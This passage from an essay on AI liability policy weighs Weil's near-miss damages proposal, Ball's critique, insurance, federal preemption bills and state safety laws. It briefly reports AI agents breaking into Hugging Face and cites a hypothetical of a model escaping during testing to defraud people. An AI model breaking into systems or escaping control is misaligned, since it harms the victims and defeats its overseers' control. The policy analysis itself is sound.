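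The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which comes close to the kind of near miss Weil describes. If one expert put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.01% and another at 1%, the award would be $100 million by the first estimate and $10 billion by the second. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury knows more when it makes its estimate because it has seen how a system failed. That is a fair defence of juries against regulators, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise.

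The plan also works only if near misses are much more likely than catastrophes. In the $10 trillion example, the developer would lose its own $1 trillion in a catastrophe and ignore the other $9 trillion. A near miss can cost it at most $1 trillion, so near misses would have to be at least nine times as likely as catastrophes for the penalties to cover that $9 trillion. If courts never imposed more than $100 billion, near misses would have to be at least 90 times as likely.

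Weil accepts that his approach works badly if warning shots are rare. In a discussion below the summary, he says liability might lead companies to prevent the small accidents that result in damages without reducing the risk of large ones. He would therefore base damages partly on whether the precautions that prevent the small harm also prevent the large one.

Lawsuits can't make a developer liable for every harm it contributes to. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out a system that hurt someone, no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil thinks openly published models may need direct regulation for this reason. He was still presenting the same liability framework in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's talk notice, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

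### Ball's case against liability

Ball accepts tort law for most uses of AI but objects to suing the developers of advanced models over what their customers do. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. A power company pays if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it because a criminal used electricity. Developers can be liable only for foreseeable harm, but almost anything people do with intelligence is foreseeable, so this limit would protect them little. Ball imagines someone selling water that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should pay for everything that people do afterwards.

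The comparison with electricity is limited because a power company cannot tell a fraudster's current from anyone else's, while an AI developer that runs its own model can see requests and refuse them. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards developers should adopt. His argument is stronger for openly published models, because their developers cannot monitor how people use them. He warns that any liability rule would in practice be strict liability for those developers, since a closed model can always have better safeguards.

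Ball also expects plaintiffs to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had harmed someone with it, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, even if it had played only a small part.

Weil responds to the worry about innovation by arguing that developers who pay for their risks will drop only projects whose risks outweigh their benefits. He says that if AI brings wide benefits that developers can't charge for, governments should subsidise those directly. His argument assumes that courts get damages roughly right, which Ball doubts because juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries.

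Weil largely agrees with Ball's complaint that judges and juries would write the first rules. He wants legislatures to set the liability rules before the first case, because companies change their behaviour in response to the damages they expect to pay. A statute could settle when a developer is liable but not the size of a near-miss award, so Ball's objection still applies to the most original part of Weil's plan.

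*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what jurors would do. The researchers asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in short accounts of AI accidents, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% gave some of the blame to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on how they were counted, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed the system.

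This matters because in some states a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Where victims can still recover, shifting blame to them reduces the damages the company pays and so its reason to take care. The participants answered alone online, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so real juries may behave differently. But the result suggests juries may be less hostile to AI companies than Ball fears.

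Ball makes one exception to his criticism of liability. He wrote in 2025 that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and began defrauding people. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in concerns much the same kind of escape, so even a critic of liability could accept the principle behind the suit.

His alternative is a system of private regulators, licensed by a government commission. A developer that chose to join one and undergo a yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission withdrew a lax regulator's licence, every developer that regulator had certified would lose this protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid the most lenient regulator. The plan replaces an unpredictable jury with a published standard, but certified developers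 would have less reason to exceed that standard.

### Insurance

Insurance could in principle solve the judgment-proof problem. An insurer that covered the whole $10 trillion would have to charge at least $10 billion a year for a 1-in-1,000 annual risk. Halving the risk would save the developer $5 billion a year in premiums, which is what the reduction is worth to society. The developer would also pay every year, whether or not a disaster had happened.

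No such policy exists. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). OpenAI's cover was reportedly $300 million at most in 2025. Halving a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of paying out that much would save an insurer only $150,000 a year on average, too little to pay for serious inspections.

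Insurance can also make companies careless because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem called moral hazard. Trout concludes that insurers reduce harm only when their inspections, pricing and conditions outweigh moral hazard, and that this will not happen by itself in advanced AI. He proposes legally requiring developers to insure against catastrophes only, through one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers it covers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so would want the others inspected. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although other organisations funded the research.

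Weil would require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a company could release a model only if it found an insurer or enough investors' money to back it. Since nobody sells trillions of dollars of insurance, a strict version of this rule would work as a ban. It could slow AI more than any ruling in the tally slowed its industry, but legislators would have to pass it.

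Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that owes victims nothing has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Liability and Insurance Comments* to a California working group that had treated insurance as a tool that could work on its own.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would raise total insurance costs, perhaps by more than the added safety is worth, because it would make companies insure against losses that victims' own policies already cover. This is a good argument about ordinary injuries but a weaker one about catastrophes, which hardly anyone has insured against.

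A fund could pay victims without any lawsuit. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes one for victims whose cases are too complex or uncertain to win, with the AI industry paying at least part of the cost. Like the vaccine programme, it would do more to compensate victims than to make AI companies careful.

### Shields and federal override

The greatest danger to a strategy based on liability is that legislators will remove the liability. Congress did so, at least in part, for vaccine makers, light aircraft manufacturers and suppliers of implant materials, and Florida protected cigarette companies while they appealed.

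Congress limited liability for vaccines and implants when companies stopped supplying products that people needed. It might do the same for AI if a ruling took away a popular service, and the Justice Department has already told a court that a fair use loss for AI companies would weaken national security. So a ruling severe enough to slow the industry would also be the most likely to lead Congress to limit AI companies' liability.

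A liability shield can weaken deterrence even before it becomes law, because a developer that expects protection has less reason to take care. In the $10 trillion example, if the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that Congress would limit its liability after a disaster, halving the risk is worth $0.25 billion to it instead of $0.5 billion. Trout adds that the prospect of a government bailout has a similar effect.

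Federal proposals have so far concentrated on state regulation, including a 2025 plan for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas supported the moratorium, arguing that differing state liability rules would burden small developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that it risked replacing accountability with a regulatory vacuum.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July.

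Senate negotiators were working on another bill by September. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

An AI safety bill drafted by Anthropic leaked in October. It would let a federal court block a model only if the government proved a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). It would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

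The draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks this would make it harder to get a court order restricting advanced models. If so, it would lower the already small chance that a ruling slows AI. The restriction concerns suspensions, so victims could presumably still sue for money.

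It is less clear how a ban on state laws about AI development would affect injury suits. General tort law does not target AI, so a negligence claim might survive. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft also exempt child safety laws, so suits like those against Character.AI would probably continue.

Legislatures can also widen liability. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2026) notes that states passed laws in 2025 that give people new rights to sue over harm from AI. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Political reaction could therefore widen or narrow liability, but the earlier industries mostly won protection once their products were at stake.

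### Laws that do not wait for harm

New York and California have passed AI laws that apply before anyone is hurt (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). So has Illinois, the first state to require yearly outside audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
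| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

These laws work much faster than courts. A New York developer will have to report an incident within three days, while the median federal case that reaches trial takes more than two and a half years. The state can also enforce these laws without a victim or proof that a particular model caused a particular injury.

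The penalties are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 11 minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its May 2026 rate of $47 billion a year. The laws also leave developers to write their own safety frameworks, so a weak framework can comply.

These laws' greater value may be in making lawsuits work better. A published framework gives a jury something to compare with what the developer actually did, which partly answers Ball's complaint about rules that nobody can know in advance. Incident reports can reveal near misses that would otherwise stay secret, and the punitive damages Weil proposes are useless without that information. An audit can find a problem in time to fix it. The federal proposals to override these laws would therefore weaken liability too, even if they left every injury suit alone.

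### Which mixes the record favours

Earlier industries did best when safety rules were set in advance and companies could predict what they would pay for the harm that still occurred. Vaccine makers had both after the 1986 act, as did aircraft makers after the 1994 act. Even so, vaccine makers continued to leave the market and light aircraft production recovered only slightly.

Asbestos shows the weakness of relying mainly on lawsuits. The money came decades after the exposure, and bankruptcies led lawyers to sue companies that had merely used the material. If an AI catastrophe bankrupted the developer, lawyers might similarly sue its cloud provider and customers. Western European countries stopped using asbestos with far fewer lawsuits, so regulation can end a dangerous practice without mass litigation.

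Nuclear power suggests that regulation can slow an industry more than liability does. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what nuclear companies would owe after an accident and required them to buy insurance up to that limit. Weil says the accompanying safety rules, strengthened after 1974, almost entirely stifled the industry. He probably overstates the rules' effect, since high construction costs and competition from other fuels also held the industry back. He rejects this model for AI because engineers knew how to make a reactor safe, whereas no set of rules can yet make highly capable AI safe.

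The tobacco settlement's charge on each pack is harder to apply to AI. Cigarettes do harm roughly in proportion to the number sold, so a charge that reduces sales also reduces harm. The danger from an advanced AI model depends on what it can do, and a model can be dangerous before its developer has sold anything. A charge on sales could pay for a compensation fund, but it would give developers little reason to make their next model safer.

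There is little historical evidence on whether liability reduces catastrophic risk. According to Weil's summary of his proposal, no court has based punitive damages on a disaster that did not happen. Accidents that liability prevents also produce no lawsuits to count. The evidence that lawsuits lead to safer products comes from devices that caused frequent, visible injuries, so companies could learn from each one. These devices also changed slowly enough for regulators to approve a design and inspect it for years.

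There is also little evidence on how to combine the tools for AI. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, examined several approaches to harm from AI agents and called for more research on combining them. The first Illinois audits, due in 2028, will be an early test of how outside inspection works alongside ordinary tort law, unless Congress overrides the state's law before then.
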